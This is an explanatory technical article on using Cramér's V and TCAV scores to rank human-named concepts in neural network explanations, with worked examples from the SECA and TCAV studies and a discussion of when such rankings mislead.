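# Cramér's V and TCAV scores as measures for ranking concepts in neural network explanations

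## What does it mean to rank concepts by importance?

Researchers use Cramér's V and the TCAV score to rank concepts, such as "stripes" or "flashing light", by their importance to a class that a neural network predicts. Cramér's V is a general-purpose statistic from the 1940s that measures the strength of association between two categorical variables. The TCAV score dates from 2017 and depends on the network's internal computations. Both range from 0 to 1, but they measure different things, so the same concept can rank high by one and low by the other.

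### Classifiers, layers and explanations

In *What do You Mean?*, Balayn, Soilis and colleagues (2021) studied networks that distinguish photographs of ambulances from photographs of moving vans. These networks are classifiers, which assign each input, here an image, to one class from a fixed set. The assigned class is called the predicted class, and it may be wrong.

An image enters the network as a list of numbers that give the colour of every pixel. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. The numbers that a layer computes for an image are that layer's activations. The last layer computes one number for each class, called a logit, and a normalisation step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. For example, if a network with two classes gives a photograph a logit of 4.1 for "ambulance"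 and 1.3 for "van", the probabilities are about 94% and 6%, and the predicted class is "ambulance".

A network can be split at some layer into a part that turns the image into activations and a part that turns those activations into logits. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) treats the second part as a function that takes the layer's activations and returns the logit of one class. The gradient of this function is a list of rates of change, one for each activation. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises the ambulance logit by 0.002, the entry for that activation is 0.2. A saliency map, in its simplest form, shows the gradient with respect to the pixels instead, marking the pixels that most affect one prediction. For an ambulance, the bright area might lie around the lamps on the roof.

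A saliency map is a local explanation because it explains a single prediction. Global explanations describe how a model behaves across many inputs, and, as *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes, they can also cover a subgroup of the data, such as all the images of one class. Local explanations are hard to combine into a global one. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017), which introduced TCAV, gives the example of saliency maps for two cat pictures, where brighter ears in one map don't tell a viewer how much ears matter to the class "cat". In an experiment from the same paper, 50 people looked at saliency maps from networks trained on captioned pictures and rated how much the picture and the caption had mattered. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

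### Concepts and ranked lists

A concept is a property that people can name and that an input may have, such as an object part, a colour or a texture. Researchers commonly define concepts in one of two ways. Balayn and colleagues label each image as having or lacking a concept, which can be an entity ("cross"), an attribute ("red") or a combination of these. Kim and colleagues define a concept by collecting examples of it. An analyst could define "curly" with pictures of hairstyles and textures, which need not come from the network's training data.

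*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes all concept-based methods as two steps, extracting the concepts and then giving each one an importance score. Cramér's V and the TCAV score belong to the second step. Both are used here as global scores, which measure a concept's importance for a whole class rather than its influence on the prediction for one image. *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that a high value for a concept in an image does not by itself make that concept influential in the prediction.

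People want ranked lists of concepts for two reasons, which Balayn and colleagues call validation and exploration. In validation, an auditor checks an existing suspicion, such as whether the network recognises ambulances by the blue sky behind them rather than by the cross and the flashing light. In exploration, a developer starts without a suspicion and hopes the list will reveal a dependence that nobody thought to ask about. Order matters a good deal in exploration because the list can be long, and a busy developer will look closely at perhaps ten entries. The 300 pedestrian photographs that Balayn and colleagues annotated for another task yielded 78 visual elements, before counting combinations.

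In one vehicle network, fine-tuned on only the two classes, the concept "light" ranked first with a Cramér's V of 0.61, followed by "blue light" (0.53), "cross" (0.39) and "road" (0.32). A developer would probably be content with the lights and the cross. The road is part of the background, so its place on the list is a reason to look at the training photographs again.

Kim and colleagues report a medical case of the same kind. Their network graded diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The TCAV score for a type of aneurysm was relatively high for the mild grade, although doctors associate that sign with a more severe grade. The network did often grade mild cases as moderate. The doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the model to give the sign less weight for the mild grade.

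### Three meanings of "important"

In both examples, a high score may or may not mean that the network uses the concept, depending on what the score measures. The word "important" covers at least three different relations between a concept and a class.

One way to define a concept's importance is by its association with the network's predictions. Flashing lights and the class "ambulance" are associated if the network predicts "ambulance" more often for images with a flashing light than for images without one. Cramér's V measures this association and requires only a record of which images contain the concept and which class the network predicted for each. However, a concept can be associated with a prediction without influencing it. If most ambulances in a collection stand under a blue sky and most vans stand in front of houses, "blue sky" will be associated with the prediction "ambulance"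 even if the network responds only to the flashing lights.

Sensitivity, by contrast, is about how a class's logit responds to a small change in the network's activations. The analyst finds the direction in activation space that separates images with flashing lights from other images, then calculates whether moving an ambulance image's activations slightly in that direction would raise the ambulance logit. The TCAV score is the share of ambulance images for which it would. The score does not measure how much the logit rises, so it captures only one of several forms of sensitivity.

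Sensitivity is an appealing measure of importance because a layer's activations can contain information that the rest of the network ignores. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes this as a gap between what can be decoded from the activations and what the model uses. A gradient-based score should be low for a concept that the model does not use. In practice, according to the same paper, a concept's score also includes the contributions of other concepts correlated with it.

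The remaining meaning is the effect of an intervention, which is the change in the prediction when someone adds the concept to the input or removes it and leaves everything else alone. For example, an auditor could paint out the flashing light, run the network again and compare the two predictions. This is likely what most auditors have in mind when they ask whether a network relies on something. Cramér's V does not measure this effect, because it is calculated without changing any images. The TCAV score does not measure it either, because a slope at one point gives little information about what happens when the whole light disappears, and the shifted activations need not correspond to any image a camera could take.

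An experiment in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) shows that a concept's TCAV score can differ greatly from its causal effect on a network's output. The network classified images of coloured bars as horizontal or vertical. The researchers could recolour a bar without changing its position or width, so they could compute the effect of colour exactly, as the average change in the output. They called this average the causal concept effect, or CaCE. When red and green were equally common in both classes, colour had no effect, and its TCAV score also indicated no importance. When colour correlated strongly with class in the data, colour still had no effect, but its TCAV score was 1.0, the highest possible value. The researchers think the correlation probably caused the high score.

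The experiment did not include Cramér's V, but we can infer its values from what it measures. It would be close to zero with balanced colours, and high if colour and class were strongly correlated and the network classified the bars correctly. The high value would correctly reflect the association, but it would be as misleading as the TCAV score if taken as evidence that the network uses colour.

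Interventions come closer to measuring a concept's importance, but researchers also rank concepts by association or sensitivity, largely because interventions can be hard to carry out. Recolouring a drawn bar is simple, but it is hard to remove the road from 300 photographs of ambulances without disturbing the wheels, shadows and lighting. Where researchers can arrange interventions, they use them as the standard for judging other rankings. The benchmark *LIBERTy* (2026), for explanations of language models, ranks concepts by CaCE and compares the rankings from explanation methods with that order. Every method in the comparison missed at least one of the three concepts with the largest effects.

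The original papers do not always distinguish between meanings of "importance". Kim and colleagues introduce their score by asking how sensitive a prediction of "zebra" is to the presence of stripes. This sounds like an intervention, but they compute a derivative. Balayn and colleagues define their score as the degree of association between a concept and a label, but elsewhere describe it as the concept's importance in the model's prediction. A reader who sees only the word "importance" in a table cannot tell which relation the numbers measure.

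### Where the two measures come from

Cramér (1946), in *Mathematical Methods of Statistics*, proposed one of several measures that rescale the chi-squared statistic, which statisticians use to test whether two variables are independent, to a range from 0 to 1. Goodman and Kruskal (1979), in *Measures of Association for Cross Classifications*, a reprint of papers that began to appear in 1954, judged Cramér's scale better than the others because it can reach both 0 and 1, and remarked that few people seemed to know of his measure.

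Kim and colleagues posted the paper on TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) in 2017 and published it in 2018. A concept activation vector is the direction in a layer's activations that separates examples of a concept from other examples. Researchers are still revising the TCAV score, and *α-TCAV* (2026) replaces its all-or-nothing count with a smooth function.

Balayn and colleagues used both measures in a 2021 paper. Their method, SECA ("semantic concept extraction and analysis"), computes saliency maps for a sample of images, asks people to name what they see in the salient regions, and ranks the names by Cramér's V. Because people name only what is in the salient regions, the network has some influence on which concepts are counted, even though V itself measures association. For comparison, they also ran ACE, a 2019 method that clusters image patches into candidate concepts and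 scores them with TCAV, and reported both sets of scores in one table.

### Statistical significance and strength

In SECA, Balayn and colleagues keep only the concepts with a p-value below 0.05 from a chi-squared test, then rank those by Cramér's V. The p-value is the probability of data at least as far from independence as the observed data, assuming the concept and the predicted class are independent. A small p-value is evidence that some association exists. Cramér's V is an effect size, meaning it measures how strong the association is.

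The concept "coat" shows that an association with the predicted class can be statistically significant but weak. In one experiment, researchers wrote dates, times and city names into photographs of pedestrians, using different combinations for women and men so that the network would learn to tell the classes apart by the text. "Coat" appeared in 13% of the images of women and 2% of the images of men, apparently because coats were always next to the text. It passed the significance test, but its V was only 0.19, compared with 0.5 for the highest-ranked combination of text concepts. With 300 images, a V of 0.19 corresponds to a chi-squared value of about 11, well above the 3.84 needed for significance at the 0.05 level.

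Unlike Cramér's V, the p-value depends heavily on the number of images. Goodman and Kruskal work through a table of eye and hair colour for 6,800 men, with a chi-squared value of about 1,075. Cramér's V, in its usual modern form, is about 0.28 for this table. In a sample of 68 men with the same proportions, V would still be 0.28, but chi-squared would fall to about 10.8, below the 12.6 that a table of this size needs for significance at 0.05. Ranking concepts by p-value would therefore mix up the strength of an association with the amount of data behind it. Goodman and Kruskal also argue that although chi-squared gives an excellent test of independence, neither it nor a simple function of it is necessarily a suitable measure of strength, and they had found no convincing published defence of such measures.

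Some unrelated concepts will also pass the significance filter by chance. If 78 concepts had no relation to the predicted class, about four would still pass at the 0.05 level. In a sample of 300 images, a concept that only just passes has a V of about 0.11, so most of these false positives will rank near the bottom of the list. For TCAV, Kim and colleagues similarly use a t-test over repeated runs to discard unreliable concepts, then rank the rest by score.

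## How is Cramér's V computed for a concept?

Calculating Cramér's V for a concept starts with a contingency table, which counts images by whether they contain the concept and which class the network predicted. Suppose a network classifies 150 images as ambulances and 150 as vans. A flashing light appears in 90 of the predicted ambulances and 15 of the predicted vans.

| | Predicted ambulance | Predicted van | Total |
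|---|---|---|---|
| Flashing light present | 90 | 15 | 105 |
| Flashing light absent | 60 | 135 | 195 |
| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

V measures how far the four inner counts are from the counts one would expect if the light and the predicted class were independent.

### Expected counts and chi-squared

If the light and the predicted class were independent, the light would be equally common among predicted ambulances and predicted vans. It appears in 105 of the 300 images, or 35%, so the expected number of predicted ambulances with a light is 35% of 150, or 52.5. In general, the expected count for a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the number of images. Hamada (2025), in *On the maximum of Cramér's V*, writes this as the number of images times the row's share of the images times the column's share. The expected count is also 52.5 for vans with a light, and 97.5 for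 each class without one.

The chi-squared statistic combines the gaps between observed and expected counts into one number:

χ² = sum over all cells of (observed − expected)² / expected

In this table the gap is 37.5 images in every cell, and its square is 1,406.25. Dividing by 52.5 gives about 26.8 for each cell in the top row, and dividing by 97.5 gives about 14.4 for each cell in the bottom row. The four terms add up to about 82.4.

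Cramér's V rescales this total by the number of images, n, and the dimensions of the table:

V = √( χ² / (n × min(rows − 1, columns − 1)) )

"Min" means the smaller of the two values in brackets. With two rows and two columns, that value is 1, so V is the square root of 82.4/300, or about 0.52.

Dividing chi-squared by n does not change the order of concepts within a single ranked list, because all the concepts come from the same images. The division matters when the number of images differs, as in the comparison of 6,800 men with 68. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses V for this reason to measure how far a dataset departs from its target distribution.

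### Present or absent: the two-row case

A concept that is either present or absent gives the table two rows, so "rows − 1" is 1 and the formula reduces to V = √(χ²/n) for any number of classes. *GEMCo* (2026) uses the same simplification to compare two collections of counselling conversations across dozens of categories.

*Global Interpretation of Image Classification Models via SEmantic Feature Analysis (SEFA)* (Soilis, 2020), the master's thesis that preceded SECA, gives a three-class example. The network classified images as American lobsters, great white sharks or tench, a freshwater fish. Lobster claws appeared in 80% of the lobster images and in none of the others. If the classes are equally large, χ²/n is about 0.73 and V is 0.85, as the thesis reports. Mistakenly dividing χ² by 2n because there are three classes would give 0.60.

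With only two classes there is a shortcut, which *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) gives in a comparison of statistics for two-by-two tables. If a and b are the counts in the top row and c and d those in the bottom row, then

V = |ad − bc| / √( (a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d) )

For the flashing light, this is 11,250 divided by about 21,464, or 0.52 again. Without the absolute value, the formula gives the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two variables coded as 0 and 1. Phi ranges from −1 to 1, and its sign shows the direction of the association. If the light had appeared in 15 predicted ambulances and 90 predicted vans, phi would have been −0.52, but V would still have been 0.52.

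A reader therefore needs the frequencies in each class to know which class a concept is associated with. With three classes, the association has no single direction for V to omit, but V still summarizes the whole table in one number and does not identify the class responsible. SECA attaches a class to each concept in its output and separately counts how often the concept occurs in each class.

### How SECA fills in the table

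The formula needs a record of which images contain which concepts. SECA, the method of Balayn and colleagues, obtains this record from people who look at saliency maps. It starts with a trained network and a random sample of images, 300 per task in the main experiments.

The maps are made with SmoothGrad. A plain gradient map tends to be noisy, with bright pixels scattered over irrelevant parts of the image. SmoothGrad makes several copies of the image, adds random noise to each and averages their gradient maps, which removes much of the scatter. Balayn and colleagues used ten copies per image. According to Soilis, the maps had to be sensitive to the network's parameters so that researchers could compare networks trained for the same task.

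Annotators see each image next to a copy with the saliency map overlaid as a heatmap. They draw boxes around the salient areas and type one word for the entity in each box, followed by its attributes, such as colour, length or texture. A bright patch on a pedestrian's head might be labelled "hair" with the attributes "black" and "short". Soilis preferred free text to a menu because he thought a menu would bias the annotations and miss things. He also hid the predicted class from the annotators, because otherwise they might look harder for a flashing light on predicted ambulances than on predicted vans, which would inflate V.

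In the main experiments, the researchers annotated the images themselves. In a separate test, they used crowd workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, with three workers for each batch of ten images.

Free text contains several words for the same thing, so SECA merges them. After correcting the spelling, it represents each term by a word embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that words with similar uses have similar lists. The k-means clustering algorithm then groups terms with similar embeddings, and the term nearest the centre of each group becomes the group's label. This worked for pairs such as "tooth" and "teeth" or "belly" and "stomach". It also grouped "antenna", used to describe a lobster, with words about network infrastructure, because the embeddings contain no information about the picture.

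The ranking depends on how specific the concept labels are. In a version of the fish task where the network was likely to rely on backgrounds, the separate shark concepts had V values of about 0.65 or less. When they were combined into one concept, its V was 0.83, higher than the 0.74 for background concepts. Both rankings are correct, but a developer who saw only the ranking with separate shark concepts might worry more about the background than one who saw the ranking with the combined concept.

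SECA then builds a table with one row per image and one column per concept. A cell contains 1 if an annotator attached the concept to a salient area of that image and 0 otherwise. A single annotation can put a 1 in several columns. For example, an orange cross counts towards "cross", "orange" and "orange cross", so an auditor can check whether the predictions are associated with crosses in general, orange crosses, or anything orange.

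A 0 in this table, and so "absent" in SECA's contingency tables, means that the annotators did not name the thing in a salient area of the photograph. The thing may still be in the photograph. For example, if a van had a flashing light that the saliency map left dark, the annotators would not record it.

After the table is complete, SECA applies its significance filter and ranks the remaining concepts by V. The published rankings leave out concepts with a V below 0.2 because the researchers regard such weak associations as possibly irrelevant.

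Recording only presence or absence discards the brightness of the saliency map. As an alternative, Soilis filled each cell with the average brightness inside the annotator's box. He then measured association using the point-biserial correlation, a version of ordinary correlation for one numerical and one two-valued variable. For the pedestrian photographs, the ten highest-ranked concepts and their order stayed the same. For ambulances and vans, seven of the ten stayed the same, but their order changed.

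The two versions can disagree about a concept. In the vehicle task, a window together with the side of the vehicle appeared in 61% of ambulance images and 31% of van images, giving a V of 0.29. The correlation with brightness was only 0.10 and not significant, because those areas were brighter in the vans that had them. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also avoids a yes-or-no record, using OpenCLIP, a model that relates images to text, to give each image a continuous value for each concept.

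### Predicted labels, not true ones

The columns of the contingency table are the classes the network predicts, whether or not those predictions are correct. This is a sensible choice for a method meant to explain the network. If the columns were the true classes, V would measure how well a concept separates real ambulances from real vans, and changing the network's predictions would not change the columns.

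The two versions of V can differ considerably. Suppose that 12 of the 15 predicted vans with a flashing light are really ambulances, that 12 of the predicted ambulances without a light are really vans, and that every other prediction is correct. The light then appears in 102 of 150 true ambulances and 3 of 150 true vans. V would be about 0.69 when computed with the true classes, compared with 0.52 when computed with the predictions. The light would therefore be less strongly associated with the predictions than with the true classes, even though the network would classify 92% of the images correctly.

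Some of the networks in these studies made many more errors than that. Soilis reports accuracies of about 76% for his pedestrian network and 77% for a pre-trained network on the vehicle images, so each misclassified almost a quarter of its images.

Each network produces its own saliency maps and predictions, so both variables in the table can change from one network to another. In the pre-trained vehicle network, "stripe" ranked first with a V of 0.5. After fine-tuning on the two vehicle classes, "light" ranked first. The difference could come from the predictions, from what the maps highlighted for the annotators, or from both, and researchers cannot tell which from V alone.

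### Negations and combinations

SECA adds columns for the absence of a concept and for pairs of concepts. If "light" passes the chi-squared test, a "NOT light" column contains 1 where the "light" column contains 0, and 0 where it contains 1. If "wheel" also passes, a "wheel AND light" column contains 1 only for images with both.

A concept and its negation always have the same V. Replacing "light" with "NOT light" swaps the two rows of the contingency table. Each observed count moves with its expected count, so chi-squared is a sum of the same terms in a different order. This holds for any number of classes. With two classes, V is the absolute value of phi, and the swap only reverses phi's sign.

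One such tie appears in an experiment with photographs of pedestrians. The researchers wrote a date on the women's pictures and a date with a time on the men's, then trained a network to distinguish the two classes. "Hour" and "NOT hour" share first place in SECA's list with a V of 0.93, as do "minute" and "NOT minute". With equally large classes, V would be 0.93 if annotators had named "hour" in 93% of the images in one class and none in the other.

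Soilis had added the negation, "NOT hour", because the heatmaps for women often failed to highlight the date. They seemed to highlight the place where the time would be on a man's picture, which suggested to him that the network was responding to whether a time was present. He may well be right, but the score for "NOT hour" is not additional evidence, because "hour" has a V of 0.93 and its negation must have the same value.

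Because V doesn't show the direction of an association, it can also hide a mistake. Balayn and colleagues describe the times as being on the men's pictures, but their discussion of the results associates "hour" with women and its absence with men. Soilis reports the reverse, which matches the design of the experiment. The discussion in the later paper, by Balayn and colleagues, is probably a slip, and a V of 0.93 fits both versions.

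Negation is more useful when two concepts are combined. In the vehicle task, the absence of both stripes and a flashing light had a V of 0.47 and was associated with the prediction "van". This V can differ from that of either concept alone, because the pair divides the images differently.

Pairs can also reveal an association that no single concept has. In another pedestrian experiment, half the women's pictures had only a date, and the other half had a date, a time and a city name. Half the men's pictures had a date and a time, and the other half had a date and a city name. "Hour" and "city" were therefore each present in half of both classes, and with perfect predictions and annotations each would have a V of 0. "City AND hour" would be present in half of the women's pictures and none of the men's, which gives a V of about 0.58. This is well below 1 because the other half of the women's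 pictures lack the pair. The value in SECA's results was 0.45.

According to its published description, SECA forms pairs only from concepts that have each passed the chi-squared test. If applied strictly, this rule would tend to miss "city AND hour", because neither concept should pass on its own except by chance or through annotation errors. The researchers may have tested a wider set of pairs, as Soilis did. His full table for the original pedestrian task had 1,265 columns to test without negation and 3,932 with it, and he recommended using NOT only when the absence of something was of interest.

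### Lift and decision trees

Balayn and colleagues report two other kinds of score, mainly for combinations of more than two concepts. One is lift, which scores association rules such as "if the image contains these concepts, the predicted class is ambulance". Lift is the share of ambulance predictions among images with those concepts, divided by the share of ambulance predictions among all images. A value of 1 indicates no association.

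In the flashing-light example, the network assigns 90 of the 105 images with a light, or 86%, to "ambulance". Dividing by the class's 50% share gives a lift of 1.71. The rule from "light" to "van" has a lift of 0.29, and the rule from "NOT light" to "van" has a lift of 1.38. Unlike V, lift therefore shows the direction of an association and distinguishes a concept from its negation.

Lift's weakness is that it takes little account of how common a concept is. If a concept occurs only with one class, its lift is 1 divided by that class's share of the images, whether it appears in five images or fifty. In Soilis's fish task, the 20 highest-ranked rules all had a lift of 3.19, although one covered 10% of the images and another 25%. He could remove the rare combinations by requiring a rule to cover at least a fifth of the images, but many of the remaining rules were still tied.

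Lift is also sensitive to single errors near the top of the list. In an experiment with white dates on women's pictures and yellow dates on men's, annotators recorded a white year 74 times for women and once, by mistake, for men. The mistake reduced the lift from 2 to 1.97, which put the concept in 11th place, behind a group of rules tied at 2.

The remaining scores come from a decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the concepts that ends in a predicted class. The tree learns to reproduce the network's predictions from SECA's binary table. Each path through it is a rule, and SECA reports how often the rule is correct and how many images it covers. One path for the pedestrian photographs led to "male" when the annotators had recorded none of "long", "ear", "background", "black" and "road". This rule was 96% accurate but covered only 25 of the 300 images.

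A tree adds information about concepts in context, since each question applies only to the images left after the earlier ones. V scores each column separately, so "long" and "long hair" can both rank near the top even though they describe nearly the same images. But with 78 visual elements and only 300 images, a tree can easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Balayn and colleagues recommend relying only on the tree's first few levels for individual concepts when there are few annotated images.

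### Who else ranks concepts by V?

Balayn and colleagues describe Cramér's V as common in interpretability research. They cite a 1979 article by Acock and Stavig in *Social Forces*, a sociology journal, which supports the use of V as a statistic but not the claim about interpretability. SECA and its forerunner in Soilis's thesis are the only clear examples of methods that rank a network's concepts by V in work published up to 2026, though others may mention the statistic only in passing.

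V is widely used in related work. *Equal Confusion Fairness* (2023) uses it to measure whether an automated system's correct and incorrect decisions are distributed differently across groups of people. The use closest to SECA's is probably in *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, which lists "feature importance" among the applications of V. However, the library assesses datasets and does not rank concepts to explain a network's predictions. It also recommends inspecting the contingency table alongside the value of V, which would have shown whose pictures had the hours on them.

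Recent tools for studying concepts in networks often use other scores. *ConceptTracer* (2026), for example, lets users explore how salient and selective individual neurons are for a concept. It uses the network's internal representations instead of a table of its predictions.

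## When does Cramér's V rank concepts wrongly?

Cramér's V can rank concepts wrongly for two reasons. First, the value may be a poor estimate of the association because there are too few images or because annotators labeled them inconsistently. Second, the association may be real but a poor guide to what the network relies on. Some concepts are too rare to score high, some matter only in combination with others, and some get their score because of what appears beside them in the photographs.

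### Rare concepts

Suppose a network predicts "ambulance" and "van" equally often, and a concept appears in a share p of the predicted ambulances and in none of the predicted vans. With N images in each class, the counts in the contingency table are pN and 0 in the top row, and (1 − p)N and N in the bottom row. The two-by-two formula then reduces to

V = √( p / (2 − p) )

| Share of one class's images with the concept | V |
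|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.58 |
| 20% | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.23 |
| 5% | 0.16 |

Cramér's V drops below SECA's cut-off of 0.2 when p is under about 0.077. In a sample with 150 predicted ambulances, that means 11 images or fewer.

Common concepts can therefore outrank rare ones that are much better predictors. Suppose the badge of one ambulance service appears in 20% of predicted ambulances and no predicted vans, while white paint appears in 80% of predicted ambulances and 45% of predicted vans. White paint, with a V of 0.36, ranks above the badge, with a V of 0.33. Yet the network classifies every vehicle with the badge as an ambulance, but only 64% of those with white paint.

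Whether this order is wrong depends on the question. V measures how well the presence or absence of a concept accounts for the predictions across the whole sample, and 80% of the predicted ambulances have no badge. The opposite order would be more useful to an auditor who wants to know what the network does when a badge is present.

Pohle, Dimitriadis and Wermuth (2024), in *Measuring Dependence between Events*, consider this a defect of V. In one of their examples, a smallpox epidemic in Leicester in 1892–93, 2 of 199 vaccinated patients died, compared with 19 of 158 unvaccinated. V is only 0.23 for these data. Because only 21 of the 357 patients died, V could not have exceeded 0.28 even if everyone who died had been unvaccinated.

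They recommend measures that can reach 1 regardless of the row and column totals. Cole's coefficient divides the observed value by the largest value the totals allow, which gives 0.83 for the smallpox table. Yule's Q, calculated as (ad − bc)/(ad + bc), gives 0.86. These estimates are less certain than V, with a 90% confidence interval of 0.44 to 0.96 for Cole's coefficient and 0.16 to 0.30 for V.

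Both alternatives equal 1 for every concept found in only one class, whether it appears in 4 images or 120, so the top of the ranking would be full of ties, as it is with lift. They are probably more useful as a second column beside V than as a replacement for it.

The problem also affects larger tables. In *Proper Correlation Coefficients for Nominal Random Variables*, Wermuth (2025) tabulates the numbers of Christians, Jews and Muslims in Germany, Poland and Czechia. Germany has 99% of the Muslims and 95% of the Jews, so religion and country are about as strongly related as the totals permit. But V is only 0.13, because almost 95% of the people in the table are Christians.

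### Concepts that matter only in combination

A concept can have a V near 0 even though the network needs it for every prediction. Balayn and colleagues created such a case in their dataset D4. They wrote either a white date alone or a yellow date with a time on each woman's picture, and either a yellow date alone or a white date with a time on each man's. If each version makes up half of its class, half the pictures of each sex have yellow text and half have a time. Neither "yellow" nor "hour" is then associated with the class, although the two together determine it.

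The combination "yellow hour" appears in half of the women's pictures and none of the men's, so the rarity formula limits its V to 0.58. Balayn and colleagues report 0.6, the highest value in their list for D4. Sampling variation could explain the small difference, because V would be 0.6 if 53% of the sampled women's pictures had a yellow hour instead of half.

SECA could find this combination even if neither "yellow" nor "hour" passes the significance test on its own, because an object and its colour share a column from the start.

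Longer combinations are harder to detect because each one is rarer. Suppose three features are each present in half the images, independently of one another, and the class depends on whether the number present is odd or even. No single feature or pair is associated with the class. All three appear together in a quarter of the images in one class, which limits V to 0.38. The limit is 0.26 with four features and 0.18 with five, which is below SECA's cut-off.

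Testing every combination is possible in principle, but the 78 visual elements in the pedestrian photographs already form 3,003 pairs and 76,076 triples. Decision trees avoid this search by adding one question at a time, but they usually choose each question by how well it separates the classes on its own. In D4, neither "yellow" nor "hour" would score well as a first question.

### Direction and class

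V doesn't show the direction of an association or which class is responsible for it. With two classes, reporting the signed phi coefficient instead fixes this.

With three or more classes, very different patterns can have the same V. Suppose a network predicts lobster, shark and tench equally often. A concept found in 60% of the lobster images and nowhere else has a V of 0.71. A concept found in 75% of the shark images, 75% of the tench images and no lobster images also has a V of 0.71.

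A single signed number cannot solve this because, as Wermuth argues, direction has no meaning for a variable with three or more unordered values. An analyst can instead compute phi for each class against the others. In the example, the first concept scores 0.71 for lobster and −0.35 for each of the other classes, while the second has the same scores with the signs reversed. The frequencies in each class contain the same information and are easier to read.

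### Small samples and many tests

V is almost never exactly 0 in a sample, even for a concept unrelated to the predictions. It cannot be negative, so chance differences between the classes always push it up. For a two-by-two table with n images, V² averages 1/(n − 1) when the concept and the predictions are independent, so 1/√(n − 1) is a convenient measure of how large V tends to be by chance.

| Images | Typical V by chance | Smallest V with p below 0.05 |
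|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 300 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

The significance filter makes the overestimation worse in small samples. Suppose a concept has a V of 0.3 in the full image collection and an analyst annotates 20 images. The concept enters the list only if its V in the sample is at least 0.44. Whenever it appears, its score is therefore at least 0.14 too high, and it may outrank concepts that are stronger in the full collection.

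V also tends to rise by chance as the number of classes grows. With 300 images and no real association, V is typically about 0.17 for ten classes and 0.40 for fifty. If every image has a different predicted class, V is 1 for any concept that is present in some images and absent in others. *A new correlation coefficient between categorical, ordinal and interval variables* (2018) gives the same warning for tables with few records per cell.

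Bergsma (2013), in *A bias-correction for Cramér's V and Tschuprow's T*, proposed subtracting the part of the association expected by chance. With r rows and c columns, the corrected value is

V = √( max(0, χ²/n − (r − 1)(c − 1)/(n − 1)) / min(r′ − 1, c′ − 1) )

where r′ = r − (r − 1)²/(n − 1), and c′ has the same form. In a sample of 300 images, this changes a V of 0.19 to 0.18 when there are two classes. With fifty classes, it reduces a V of 0.45 to 0.20. In Bergsma's simulations, the correction was better than the ordinary V for tables larger than two by two and about equally good for two-by-two tables.

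However, the correction cannot fix a wrong ranking within one of SECA's lists. Every concept in a list has the same number of images, rows and columns, so the correction subtracts the same amount from each V² and keeps the order the same, apart from ties at 0. It also does not undo the effect of the significance filter. In the 20-image example, the smallest value that passes falls from 0.44 to 0.38, which is still above 0.3. The correction is useful for comparing lists that differ in sample size or number of classes.

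Another approach is to use estimates that are slightly biased but vary less between samples. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) describes regularised versions of phi and V of this kind.

The chi-squared test is unreliable when expected counts are small. Suppose a concept appears in 4 of 150 predicted ambulances and none of 150 predicted vans, so the expected count in each class is 2. Chi-squared is 4.05, which gives a p-value of 0.04. Fisher's exact test, which calculates the probability directly from all the ways the four images could fall into the two classes, gives about 0.12. SECA's filter would keep this concept, but its 0.2 cut-off would then remove it.

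*Metric Hub* advises against using V when expected counts are very small and says that observations should be independent. Ten photographs of the same ambulance provide less evidence than photographs of ten different ambulances, but the formula treats both sets as ten observations.

The number of unrelated concepts that pass by chance also grows with the number tested. As many as 63 could pass among Soilis's 1,265 columns for the original pedestrian task. With 300 images, SECA's cut-off of V = 0.2 excludes nearly all such concepts, because an unrelated concept reaches that value only about once in 1,900 tests. With 100 images, it excludes almost none of them, because any concept that passes the significance test already has a V of nearly 0.2 or more.

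*StereoTales* (2026), a framework for finding stereotypes in language models, combines several of these remedies. It uses Fisher's test, with p-values estimated by random simulation, because many samples were too small for chi-squared. It then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and requires the k-th to be below 0.05 × k divided by the number of tests. This limits the expected share of false findings among the associations kept. Finally, it calculates Bergsma's corrected V and keeps only values above a threshold (0.3 for a table with two rows).

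### How many images are enough?

Balayn and colleagues tested how SECA's results change with the number of images. For each task they annotated 800 images and used 400 of them to produce a reference list of concepts. They then drew samples of 20 to 400 images from the other half and compared the resulting lists with the reference, repeating the process ten times.

Concepts with a V above 0.4 in the reference list reappeared with only 100 images. Of the reference concepts with a V above 0.2, at least 90% reappeared with 200 images and nearly all with 300. Many concepts with a lower V were still missing with 400 images.

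Precision, the share of concepts in the new list that were also in the reference, moved in the opposite direction, falling from 1 with the smallest samples to 0.93 with 200 images and 0.9 with 300. In a sample of 20 images with ten in each class, a concept found in only one class must appear in at least four images to pass the test, so the list contains only common, strongly associated concepts. With larger samples, more weakly associated concepts also pass, and most of the errors had a V below 0.2.

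The average error in V was 0.2 with 20 images, close to the V that chance alone produces, and fell to 0.026 with 300 images. A difference of 0.05 between two concepts is therefore meaningless in the smallest samples. It may be meaningful in SECA's main experiments, although a single concept's error can exceed the average.

These results show that SECA gives similar answers on different samples, but not that those answers are correct. SECA itself produced the reference list, so a misleading concept that appears in both halves of the data counts as a success.

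### Concepts that occur together

More images do not help when a concept is associated with the prediction only because it appears alongside something else. The concept "coat", which had a V of 0.19 in an experiment with planted text, is a small example. Balayn and colleagues suggest that such low-scoring concepts either influence the network occasionally or are noise from saliency maps that spread into neighbouring areas. V cannot distinguish between these explanations.

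A larger association can arise in the same way. Suppose 120 of 150 real ambulances and 30 of 150 real vans stand under a blue sky, and a network classifies 90% of each group correctly regardless of the sky. "Blue sky" then appears in 111 of the 150 predicted ambulances and 39 of the 150 predicted vans, giving a V of 0.48. The sky has no effect on the predictions, but its V would place it near the top of many of SECA's lists.

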